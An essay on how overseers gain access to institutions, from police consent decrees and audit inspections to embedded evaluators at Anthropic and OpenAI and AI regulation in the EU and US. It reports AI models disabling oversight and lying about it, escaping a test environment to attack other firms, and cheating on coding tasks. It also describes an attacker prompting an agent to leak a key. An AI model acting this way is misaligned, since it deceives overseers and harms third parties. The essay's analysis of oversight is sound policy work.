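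In 1997, Pittsburgh agreed to the first of the city decrees in Chanin's study. Most of that decree ended in September 2002. Researchers from the Vera Institute of Justice returned about a year later and concluded that the reforms had survived. Many officers resented the process, but the new training, the inspections and the system for identifying troubled officers were all still in place.

Chanin looked again with a decade of data and also examined Washington, D.C., and Cincinnati, whose agreements with the Justice Department worked much like consent decrees.

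| City | Federal oversight | Allegations against officers | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1997–2002 | 556 a year during oversight, 822 a year in the six years after | 1,033 incidents a year in 2003–2005, 1,427 a year in 2006–2012 |
| Washington, D.C. | 2001–2008 | 563 a year in 2001–2007, 1,259 in 2009 | Fell in 2008 and 2009, rose 23% in 2012 |
| Cincinnati | 2002–2007 | Excessive-force allegations fell 36% between 2006 and 2012 | Fell 46% between 2002 and 2012 |

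Pittsburgh's gains seem to have eroded. Allegations against officers rose, which could simply mean that residents had become more willing to complain, but the police bureau's own count of force incidents also rose while crime fell. The bureau disciplined fewer officers over the same period. Much of the change came after Robert McNeilly, the police chief who had carried out the reforms, left in January 2006. When the civilian review board, the city's remaining overseer, tried to investigate arrests at the 2009 G-20 summit, the mayor's office went to court to keep documents from it. The mayor later replaced five of the board's seven members.

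Cincinnati did much better. Fewer people complained about its police, even though the department had made it easier to do so, by phone or email and even anonymously. The city had also signed a separate settlement with community groups and the local police union, so people other than federal officials had a stake in the reforms. This may be why the reforms lasted, although Chanin leaves the explanation to future research.

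The results in Washington are harder to interpret. Allegations jumped after federal oversight ended, but civil suits over force unrelated to protests had declined during the reforms and stayed low. However, more than 90 officers were arrested between 2009 and 2012, even though the reforms included a system for spotting problem officers early.

Three cities are too few to show how long reforms usually last. Of the 24 jurisdictions under formal reform, 11 had reached compliance, and only these three were willing or able to share the data. Departments that had slipped badly had good reason not to share theirs, so the true record could be worse. Chanin draws no causal conclusions, but he argues that ending oversight suddenly signals to a department that reform needs no further attention. He recommends periodic outside checks after oversight ends.

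Oakland, California, will soon provide another test. Its police came under court oversight in 2003, after a rookie reported that a group of officers known as the Riders had been beating people and planting evidence. In May 2026 the monitor found the department in compliance with all 51 required reforms for the first time. By September it had slipped again, completing fewer than 85% of serious misconduct investigations within 180 days. Some civil rights groups asked for at least another year of oversight, but Judge William Orrick ended it on 29 September, saying that the court should "get out of the way", according to AP's *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026).

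Orrick had a reasonable case for ending oversight, since a court that waits for perfect compliance might never leave, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose the decision. But the department had met all the requirements at once for only a few months in 23 years, and it began to miss one before the monitor left. Oakland would have been a good place to try the follow-up checks that Chanin recommends.

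### When the Justice Department changes its mind

Oversight can also end before reform has begun. Law360 counts 14 investigations under President Obama that led to consent decrees. The first Trump administration opened one investigation, into a narcotics unit in Springfield, Massachusetts. The Biden administration opened 12 and published critical findings in 11, but had little time left to turn them into settlements. Louisville, Kentucky, reached an agreement in December 2024 and Minneapolis in January 2025. Neither agreement had a judge's approval when Donald Trump returned to office.

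In April 2025 Trump gave the Justice Department 60 days to review all decrees and to "modify, rescind, or move to conclude" those that unduly impeded police work, Sahan Journal reported. On 21 May the department moved to dismiss the Louisville and Minneapolis lawsuits. *Mayor Greenberg Announces Community Commitment* (2025), from the Louisville mayor's office, reports that the department said it would not file answers to the Louisville judge's questions about the agreement. The department also dropped its findings about several other police forces, including Phoenix's and Memphis's.

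The Justice Department justified the dismissals in *The U.S. Department of Justice's Civil Rights Division Dismisses Biden-Era Police Investigations*, arguing that the lawsuits had treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination and relied on incomplete data. Kristen Clarke, who had led the Civil Rights Division under Biden, replied that the findings drew on body camera footage and information from officers, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements*. The objection about disparities carries some weight against claims of discrimination, but much less against claims of excessive force, which investigators can document one incident at a time.

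Judge Paul Magnuson dismissed the Minneapolis case within days, and Judge Benjamin Beaton later dismissed the Louisville case. Although neither city had asked to be released, the federal government no longer wanted what it had sued for, and a judge has little power to make a plaintiff continue.

A year later, the ACLU published a review of police conduct in cities where the Justice Department had withdrawn. Sanders (2026) reports in *Trump’s DOJ Said Police Reform Was “Factually Unjustified”* that the review found officers in Louisville still striking people in handcuffs, and police in Minneapolis repeatedly shocking a man who had already complied with their orders. The ACLU campaigns for police reform, and a collection of incidents can't show whether conduct was improving or worsening, but these incidents make it harder to argue that the problems had gone away by themselves.

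Decrees that a judge had already approved have proved much more durable. The Justice Department was reviewing more than a dozen of them in May 2025 but could not end any without a court's agreement. Judges released Albuquerque, Seattle and New Orleans from their decrees in 2025, after years of reform in each city. *Officer shortage, backlog of misconduct cases holding up Baltimore Police consent decree* (Mann, October 2026) reports that Judge James Bredar praised Baltimore's progress but would not release its police until the city dealt with a shortage of officers and overhauled its disciplinary system.

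Even an approved decree can offer much less protection if the plaintiff gives up. Judges mostly act on what the parties bring them, so if the government and the institution both want to end the case, there may be nobody left to object. In September 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the dismissal of more than 50 school desegregation cases, all over half a century old. Some had probably outlived their purpose. But CBS News' *Justice Department terminates some school desegregation cases* (2026) reports that a watchdog group found at least 18 in which the department had supported dismissal without first asking the court to determine whether discrimination had ended.

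Cities can continue their reforms without the federal government. Louisville promised to keep its reforms and hire an independent monitor. This is better than nothing, but a future mayor could cancel the contract, and the monitor doesn't report to a judge. Minneapolis is in a stronger position because it has a separate court-enforceable agreement with the state's human rights department.

Oakland's oversight, by contrast, grew out of a class-action lawsuit by 119 private plaintiffs who said that police had abused them. It lasted through four changes of president, and the plaintiffs' lawyers were still in court when it ended. Private plaintiffs don't change their position because of an election, though they too can lose interest or run out of money.

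Frontier AI developers have no such plaintiff, and no court has ordered any of them to accept an overseer. METR works inside Anthropic under an agreement with the company, and the federal accord with six AI companies is voluntary. Either could end the way the Louisville decree did, if one party no longer wants it.

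## What overseers are allowed to see

METR works inside Anthropic under an agreement that determines how much METR can see. Overseers backed by a court or a law are in a stronger position, but they too can spend months arguing over access to files and people.

### Kinds of access

At a minimum, an institution can show an overseer documents that it has selected. The overseer can use them to check whether the institution's policies make sense, and can ask about anything the policies leave out. But it probably won't learn about problems that the institution wants to hide or hasn't noticed.

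An overseer that can search the records itself does much better. Suppose a police department has 1,000 complaint files and mishandled 50 of them. If the overseer draws 60 files at random, it has about a 96% chance of picking at least one mishandled file. If the department picks the 60, it can take them all from the other 950. This can happen without dishonesty, since a clerk who picks complete, tidy files may avoid the bad ones by accident. Overseers can also inspect buildings and machines directly, as when an environmental auditor measures a chimney's emissions instead of reading the factory's log.

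Interviews bring out information that nobody wrote down and help an overseer decide where to search. They work best in private, because an employee may not want to criticise a manager with the company's lawyer in the room.

A permanent desk inside the institution lets the overseer see changes from month to month and ask about them the same day. But the overseer may grow too close to its hosts, and a desk doesn't guarantee the other kinds of access. In 2012, the examiners based at JPMorgan Chase depended on what the bank chose to show them about its loss-making London portfolio. A US Senate subcommittee reported the next year that the bank had left data about the portfolio out of its routine reports to them and had answered their questions with general assurances.

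### Evidence from audit inspections

The effect of access is hard to measure, because institutions that let overseers in tend to differ from those that don't. US audit regulation offers an unusually good comparison. In 2002, after Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Some of those firms are in countries whose governments have refused to let the board's inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not.

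The auditors open to inspection did better on three measures. They issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not survive the coming year. They reported more material weaknesses, meaning serious faults in a client's financial controls. Their clients engaged in less earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are.

The two groups did not differ observably before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors were better all along. The gap also appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so the American inspectors seem to have added something to local supervision. More warnings are not always better, since an auditor who fears inspectors might also warn about healthy clients, but that fear would not as easily explain the lower earnings management. Some other change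 in the same years, in the countries that let inspectors in, could still explain the gap.

In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied foreign auditors registered with the PCAOB, looking at their clients without a US listing, across 55 countries. Audits of these clients improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of knowing that inspectors might come. The firms had probably changed how they worked in general, not just on the audits that inspectors were likely to read.

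Inspectors got full access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong only in 2022, after Congress had passed a law that could stop Chinese companies' shares from trading in the US. In that first round, the board found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Eight audits are a tiny sample, and the deficiency rate across all audits was probably lower because the board tends to pick risky ones.

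### Apple and Facebook

In July 2013 federal judge Denise Cote ruled that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. She ordered the company to improve its antitrust policies and training, and in October she appointed Michael Bromwich to monitor the work for two years. Bromwich was a former inspector general of the Justice Department and had earlier monitored the reform of the Washington, D.C., police.

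Soon after becoming Apple's monitor, Bromwich asked for documents and for interviews with senior executives and directors. Apple argued that he should wait until its new policies were ready, 90 days after his appointment, and that he was acting like an investigator. It also objected to his fees and to interviews without its lawyers. By the end of the year, Bromwich told the court that he had received far less access than in a comparable period of his three earlier monitorships.

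Cote refused to suspend the monitorship, and so did an appeals court in February 2014. But the appeals court read Bromwich's job narrowly. He could check whether Apple had sound policies and taught them to its staff, but he couldn't investigate whether the staff obeyed the law. He could demand only documents and interviews relevant to the policies and training.

By then the dispute had taken up about four months of the monitor's two-year term, and Apple kept trying to have him removed until the appeals court ruled against it again in 2015. That October, the Justice Department recommended ending the monitorship. It said Apple's programme had improved a great deal, although the company had never really cooperated with its monitor.

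The reform may still have worked. Apple's concern had some basis, since a monitor who has an open-ended remit and charges by the hour has a reason to keep looking. A more detailed order might have avoided much of the dispute by settling in advance when interviews could start, what they could cover and who could sit in.

A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments and found that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively enough from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, during that period, the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data on Facebook users that a researcher had collected through a personality quiz. The public did not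 learn until 2018 that the data might cover as many as 87 million people.

PwC may have been right about the controls it tested. The researcher had collected most of the data in 2014, and Facebook tightened its rules on what apps could learn about a user's friends soon afterwards. But a thorough assessment would have examined what Facebook did about apps that had broken its rules, and the newspaper report was an obvious place to start.

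The FTC's 2019 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, suggests that the agency saw the method as part of the problem. It requires the assessor to gather facts, sample and test independently, and not to rely mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. Bromwich at least knew what Apple was refusing him, whereas an assessor who works from the company's own account may never find out what is missing.

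### Access to AI models and the people who build them

An evaluator with the least access to an AI model types in prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than this. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so a failure that needs unusual wording can easily stay hidden. With access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, the evaluator can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure. The evaluator can also study the model's internal activity or fine-tune the model, which ARC could not do with GPT-4. They also asked for information from outside the model, including its training data, its code, and the results of the company's own tests.

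Even without a model's weights, overseers benefit from seeing its reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from customers. In 2024, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 without seeing this text. In one example, the model disabled a mechanism meant to oversee it and denied this when questioned. Apollo had to ask the model to summarise its own reasoning, and OpenAI warned in its published account that these summaries might not be faithful. A summary from a model that has just lied is a poor substitute for the reasoning it wrote at the time.

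Evaluators can also ask for checkpoints, copies of the model that the developer saves during training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Comparing checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared, and whether later training removed it or perhaps only taught the model to hide it. Training records help explain why the behaviour appeared. For example, if a model cheats on coding tasks, the records may show that cheating earned it high scores.

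Logs of how a company uses its own model internally can reveal harm that happens before release. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that starts running copies of itself without permission or tries to corrupt the training of its successor. After OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a METR team spent six days on OpenAI's premises to form its own view of what had happened, according to Willison (2026). The team read thousands of logs on laptops that OpenAI supplied, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家 (*应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限*, 2026).

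Staff can explain what the records mean and sometimes contradict the obvious reading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the evidence: benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, all between 12 August and 29 October. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI help had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR concluded that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October, but it had to hear the hiring explanation to weigh it.

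The same project showed how much a private document can add to a public one. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report had much less reason to think the company was so close to that threshold.

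### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's access to Anthropic has grown in stages. For a review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. For the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic shared five passages that it had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This evidence was useful, but Anthropic had chosen most of it or prepared it in reply to METR's questions.

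The October 2026 arrangement goes much further. Six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). IT之家 reports that they have roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues in that area. METR takes no payment for this, and Anthropic can require some redactions but can't block publication. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations similar access.

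The comparison with the risk team is useful because METR can check it. If Anthropic's risk staff can open a set of logs and METR can't, METR has less access than the company promised.

OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November. Each has its own question and its own list of things it may see.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
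| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards success), including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
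| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, found by analysing the inside of the model | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, after an earlier exercise in which METR tried to find its weak points.

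Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of these arrangements. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, using OpenAI's devices. The models they study will include at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce can't publish results about it. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is an easy safeguard against the Facebook problem, because readers will know at least some of what the assessor did not see.

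Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it seems a lot like contract work for OpenAI (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026, quotes the terms at length). That seems fair. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to oversight.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

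Sam Altman promised employee-like access on 12 September, to match an offer by Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues that the pilots do not meet that commitment, though he is glad that OpenAI chose good partners when nobody was forcing it to act. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The most specific criticism comes from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

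OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

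This is a decent defence for pilots, since Transluce doesn't need to read Slack to judge whether a test for deception works. But the defence doesn't explain why Altman promised something else, and a narrow scope only works well when somebody already knows where the problem is likely to be. Von Arx made this point about interviews, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots."

The approval rule may also discourage the most useful conversations, because an employee who isn't on the list can't properly discuss a safety concern with Apollo without the company knowing. Apple wanted its lawyers in the room for much the same reason that OpenAI wants notice. Companies do have legitimate secrets to protect, but both requirements probably have the same effect on a nervous employee.

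The pilots are also short. Six weeks or four months can show how a company works at one time, but the company may be using quite different models and safeguards by the following summer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment that covers at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

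Access alone is not enough. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside it, EconoTimes reported. An evaluator with all of a company's logs but no good way to search them could easily miss something important.

### Whether access causes leaks

Developers have a serious reason to limit what outsiders see, since every organisation that holds their secrets is another target for attackers. The danger is real for METR, which disclosed in August 2026 that it had two security incidents earlier in the year (METR, 2026).

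In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had used AI to write the app that controlled them, and a flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and prompted an agent to reveal the key it used to access a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of computing credits. METR didn't notice for some time because it was used to running very large tests and the credits were free, with no spending limit.

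In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. In the same weeks, a bug in METR's public website for viewing AI transcripts exposed a database of unpublished results. METR had intended the database to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive output had ended up in it by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

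METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, and its outside security consultant confirmed the findings on the first. Separating secrets helped in March, because the researcher whose key leaked had no access to sensitive material. It helped less in May, when METR was partly lucky that the person who found the flaw was honest. METR had described many of its safeguards in February, a month before the first incident. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model could see its output, it said, and they referred to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private conversation. These rules are sensible, but a codename doesn't protect data that someone puts in the wrong database.

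Both incidents involved METR's own systems, which is a reason to have evaluators work inside the developer's systems instead. Casper and Ezell had already suggested in 2024 that on-site access could let auditors study a model without taking it away, and GovAI argues that embedded assessments can combine deeper access with stronger security controls. METR's staff at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI use the company's equipment, so the most sensitive files need not leave its network.

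Evaluators can still remember secrets after they leave, but so can employees. A developer with thousands of employees takes on little extra risk from six evaluators if it checks them as carefully. OpenAI can already screen Transluce's team for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Once a developer has screened evaluators, security is a weak reason to keep them away from most staff. It is a better reason to withhold particular secrets that have little to do with safety, and METR restricts information among its own researchers in much the same way.

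## Powers to compel evidence

Some overseers can compel an unwilling institution to hand over evidence, which METR cannot do at Anthropic. Their best-known tool is the subpoena, a legal order for documents or testimony. Subpoenas tend to be slower and narrower than people expect.

### How a subpoena works

A review board can issue a subpoena only if a law or a city ordinance gives it that power. *Freddy D’Agastino, et al. vs. The City of Miami, et al* (Lewis, 2017), a Florida Supreme Court opinion, quotes the steps that an ordinance set for Miami's Civilian Investigative Panel, which looks into complaints against the city's police. Any request for a subpoena went first to the panel's independent lawyer, who had to consult the state prosecutor's office before approving or refusing it. Then seven panel members had to vote in favour.

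Next, someone formally delivers ("serves") the order to the person or company it names. The order gives a date for the documents or testimony. Many recipients comply, often after negotiating over how much they must produce. A recipient who objects can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the order, usually by arguing that the overseer had no authority to issue it, or that the material is irrelevant, too expensive to find, or legally confidential.

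If the recipient ignores a subpoena, the board has to ask a judge to enforce it because it can't seize the files itself. US judges generally do so if the inquiry falls within the board's authority and the demand is clear and reasonably relevant. The recipient faces serious penalties only for disobeying the judge's order, which is contempt of court. The judge can then impose a fine that grows every day or jail the person until they comply.

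Miami's panel had to go to court to get evidence from the city's police chief, John Timoney, who argued that it had no jurisdiction to investigate. A judge ordered him to testify and provide documents, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2008.

### What a subpoena cannot reach

Courts will not force anyone to disclose privileged material. The main example is confidential communication between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Investigators can still ask about the underlying facts, but a company that has its lawyers run an internal investigation can often keep the interview notes and the report to itself. People can also refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. Miami's panel had to explain this to city employees before they testified, and an employee who refused for that reason could not be penalized at work.

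A subpoena also can't produce evidence that nobody recorded. If an AI developer doesn't save a model's raw reasoning during an internal test, a court can't recover it. Finding out how the model would behave in a new situation requires running it, which a power to demand documents doesn't necessarily allow.

The hardest evidence to get is whatever the overseer doesn't know to ask for, since a subpoena has to describe the evidence it covers. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that by 30 September the company had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. An investigator who had asked in August only for records of the Hugging Face attack would have missed most of this. If an investigator instead asks for everything about security, the company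 can object to the burden or reply with millions of pages.

### The rulings on Miami and Newark

Miami voters got their panel after federal prosecutors indicted five officers and police were involved in a series of shootings. According to the Justice Department's COPS Office, a coalition of community groups lobbied in 2001 for the city charter change that made the panel possible.

In March 2009 the panel received a complaint about Lieutenant Freddy D'Agastino's conduct during a traffic stop. The police department's internal affairs unit investigated first, interviewing the complainant, D'Agastino and two other officers under oath. In just under five weeks it declared the case inconclusive because the accounts conflicted and there were no independent witnesses. Nine days later the panel issued a subpoena for D'Agastino's testimony. He and the police union sued, and the case lasted until June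 2017, including three years in which one appeals court considered whether to rehear it.

The courts had to decide whether a state law, the Police Officers' Bill of Rights, allowed the panel's investigation. The law requires every police department to have a procedure for investigating complaints, and makes that "the procedure" regardless of any other law or ordinance. Lower courts saw no conflict, reasoning that the law covered only a department's own investigations and that the panel could not discipline anyone. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed and overturned their decision to the extent that it upheld the panel's power to subpoena D'Agastino, according to Justia's *D’Agastino v. City of Miami* (2017). FlaglerLive's *Citizens’ Review Panel May Not Force Testimony From Cops* (2017) reported that the ruling was unanimous.

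The panel's director and an ACLU lawyer, Beamud and Baker (2017), called the ruling narrow and wrote that the panel would continue its work. The panel did keep other ways of getting information, such as its right under Miami's ordinance to receive each finished internal affairs report within three working days. But losing the chance to question the officer mattered a lot in a case that depended on one person's word against another's.

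Newark, New Jersey, gave its police review board more power than most. The board could issue subpoenas and investigate complaints at the same time as the police did, and its factual findings would bind the city's public safety director unless they were clearly wrong. The police union sued before the board had done much. A trial judge struck down nearly all of the board's powers, and an appeals court restored most of them, including the subpoena power but not the binding findings.

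In August 2020 the state's highest court took the subpoena power away again in *Fraternal Order of Police, Newark Lodge No. 12 v. City of Newark* (New Jersey Courts, 2020). The court held that a city council can issue subpoenas because it makes laws, and may delegate that power to a committee of its own members, but that existing state law didn't let it delegate the power to a board of citizens. The court also barred the board from investigating a complaint while internal affairs was doing so. The board could still investigate complaints that internal affairs had not taken up, and review internal affairs' overall performance.

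The vote was 6 to 1, the Associated Press (2020) reported. Chief Justice Stuart Rabner dissented, arguing that state law already anticipated oversight boards with subpoena power. The majority said that the legislature could grant that power. When the court ruled, the board had members but had not investigated any complaints, according to Police1.

Both cities lost because they had tried to create by local ordinance a power that conflicted with state law. Neither court held that civilian oversight was a bad idea, and the Florida court expressly declined to address that question. State laws on AI could have the same weakness if Congress passes a law that overrides them.

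### Duties to cooperate

Miami's internal affairs unit got D'Agastino's sworn account within weeks and without a subpoena. Police officers generally have to answer their employer's questions about their work. Under US Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s, a department can dismiss an officer who refuses, as long as prosecutors can't use the compelled answers against the officer in a criminal case. The panel, which could not dismiss him for refusing, spent eight years in court and lost.

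The eight years are an extreme example, since much of the fight was over whether the panel could issue subpoenas at all. Even so, an overseer should usually get evidence faster through a duty to cooperate than through a subpoena. An employee who breaches the duty immediately risks their job and must go to court to challenge the punishment. If someone refuses a subpoena, the overseer must go to court to enforce it, and the recipient often loses little by waiting.

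New York City's charter imposes a similar duty on its police department, which must cooperate with the city's outside complaint board and give it the records it requests. But *ProPublica* reported in 2020 that the board was still waiting months for body-camera footage. The duty needs someone willing to punish breaches, and a police commissioner may not want to.

American audit regulation has a better way to compel evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects accounting firms, has to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to issue subpoenas. It rarely needs them, because it can suspend or revoke the registration of a firm that refuses to cooperate, and unregistered firms can't audit companies listed in the United States.

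Subpoenas are still useful where no such duty applies, for example with former employees or other companies that hold records. They are also a fallback when an institution stops cooperating.

Voluntary access can go deeper than access compelled by law. METR's team can browse Anthropic's internal systems, for example, and no government agency is known to have staff who can do the same. But a company can withdraw voluntary access after a disagreement. It can't withdraw access required by law, though the law usually limits that access to particular questions. The two can support each other, because a company may give more access to an evaluator it chose if the alternative is a compulsory investigation.

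### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission probably now has the strongest powers of any government over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can request documents and information. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could spread across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then provide access, which can include the source code. The Commission can therefore produce new evidence about how a model behaves, which overcomes one of the main limits of a subpoena.

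The Commission doesn't need a judge's order for any of this. A company that refuses access, ignores a request or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers in earnest. After the two companies' agents hacked other firms, the Commission's AI Office asked them how they contain and test their models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were assessing the replies by 6 December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

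Some lawyers dispute that the Act applies. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment. One possible reply is that the break-in counts as testing "in real world conditions", which the exclusion doesn't cover. But the Act defines such testing as planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and the escape was accidental. A stronger reply is that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning when its main training run starts, which suggests that these duties apply before release.

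That seems convincing for a model that the company later sells in Europe, but much less so for one that never leaves the company. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have strong powers over released models but very little power over internal ones, where Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks arise.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on what companies report. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which the public would not otherwise see. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

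The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if somebody dies or is injured. Otherwise, the event may count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A company could argue that many of the hacks of 2026 fall outside this definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report.

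| | What developers must provide | Time limit | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Information on request, and access to the model for evaluation | Set in each request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation |
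| RAISE Act (New York) | Published framework, incident reports | 72 hours for incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The time limits in the two state laws matter only if the company notices an incident and classifies it as one. Neither law gives state officials the Commission's power to test a model.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has general subpoena powers that don't depend on SB 53. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena seeking more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Less than seven weeks later the state sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California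 Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). That is quick compared with Miami's eight years, although the state may have relied largely on facts that OpenAI had already disclosed.

### Federal investigations

The White House accord with the AI companies is not binding, so federal investigators have mostly had to rely on older laws. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic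 execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce it if the company won't comply.

The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it is poorly suited to the danger of losing control of an AI system. An agent that attacks another company during a test, for example, may not have harmed any consumer. But the FTC can investigate whether a developer told the truth about its safeguards. The state laws help because the safety frameworks published under them give investigators specific statements to check.

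The FTC's investigation also covers the evaluator METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR may hold records that would help the FTC understand what happened. But developers may tell METR less if they expect its notes to end up with the government, which is a risk since much of what METR learns comes from people speaking freely.

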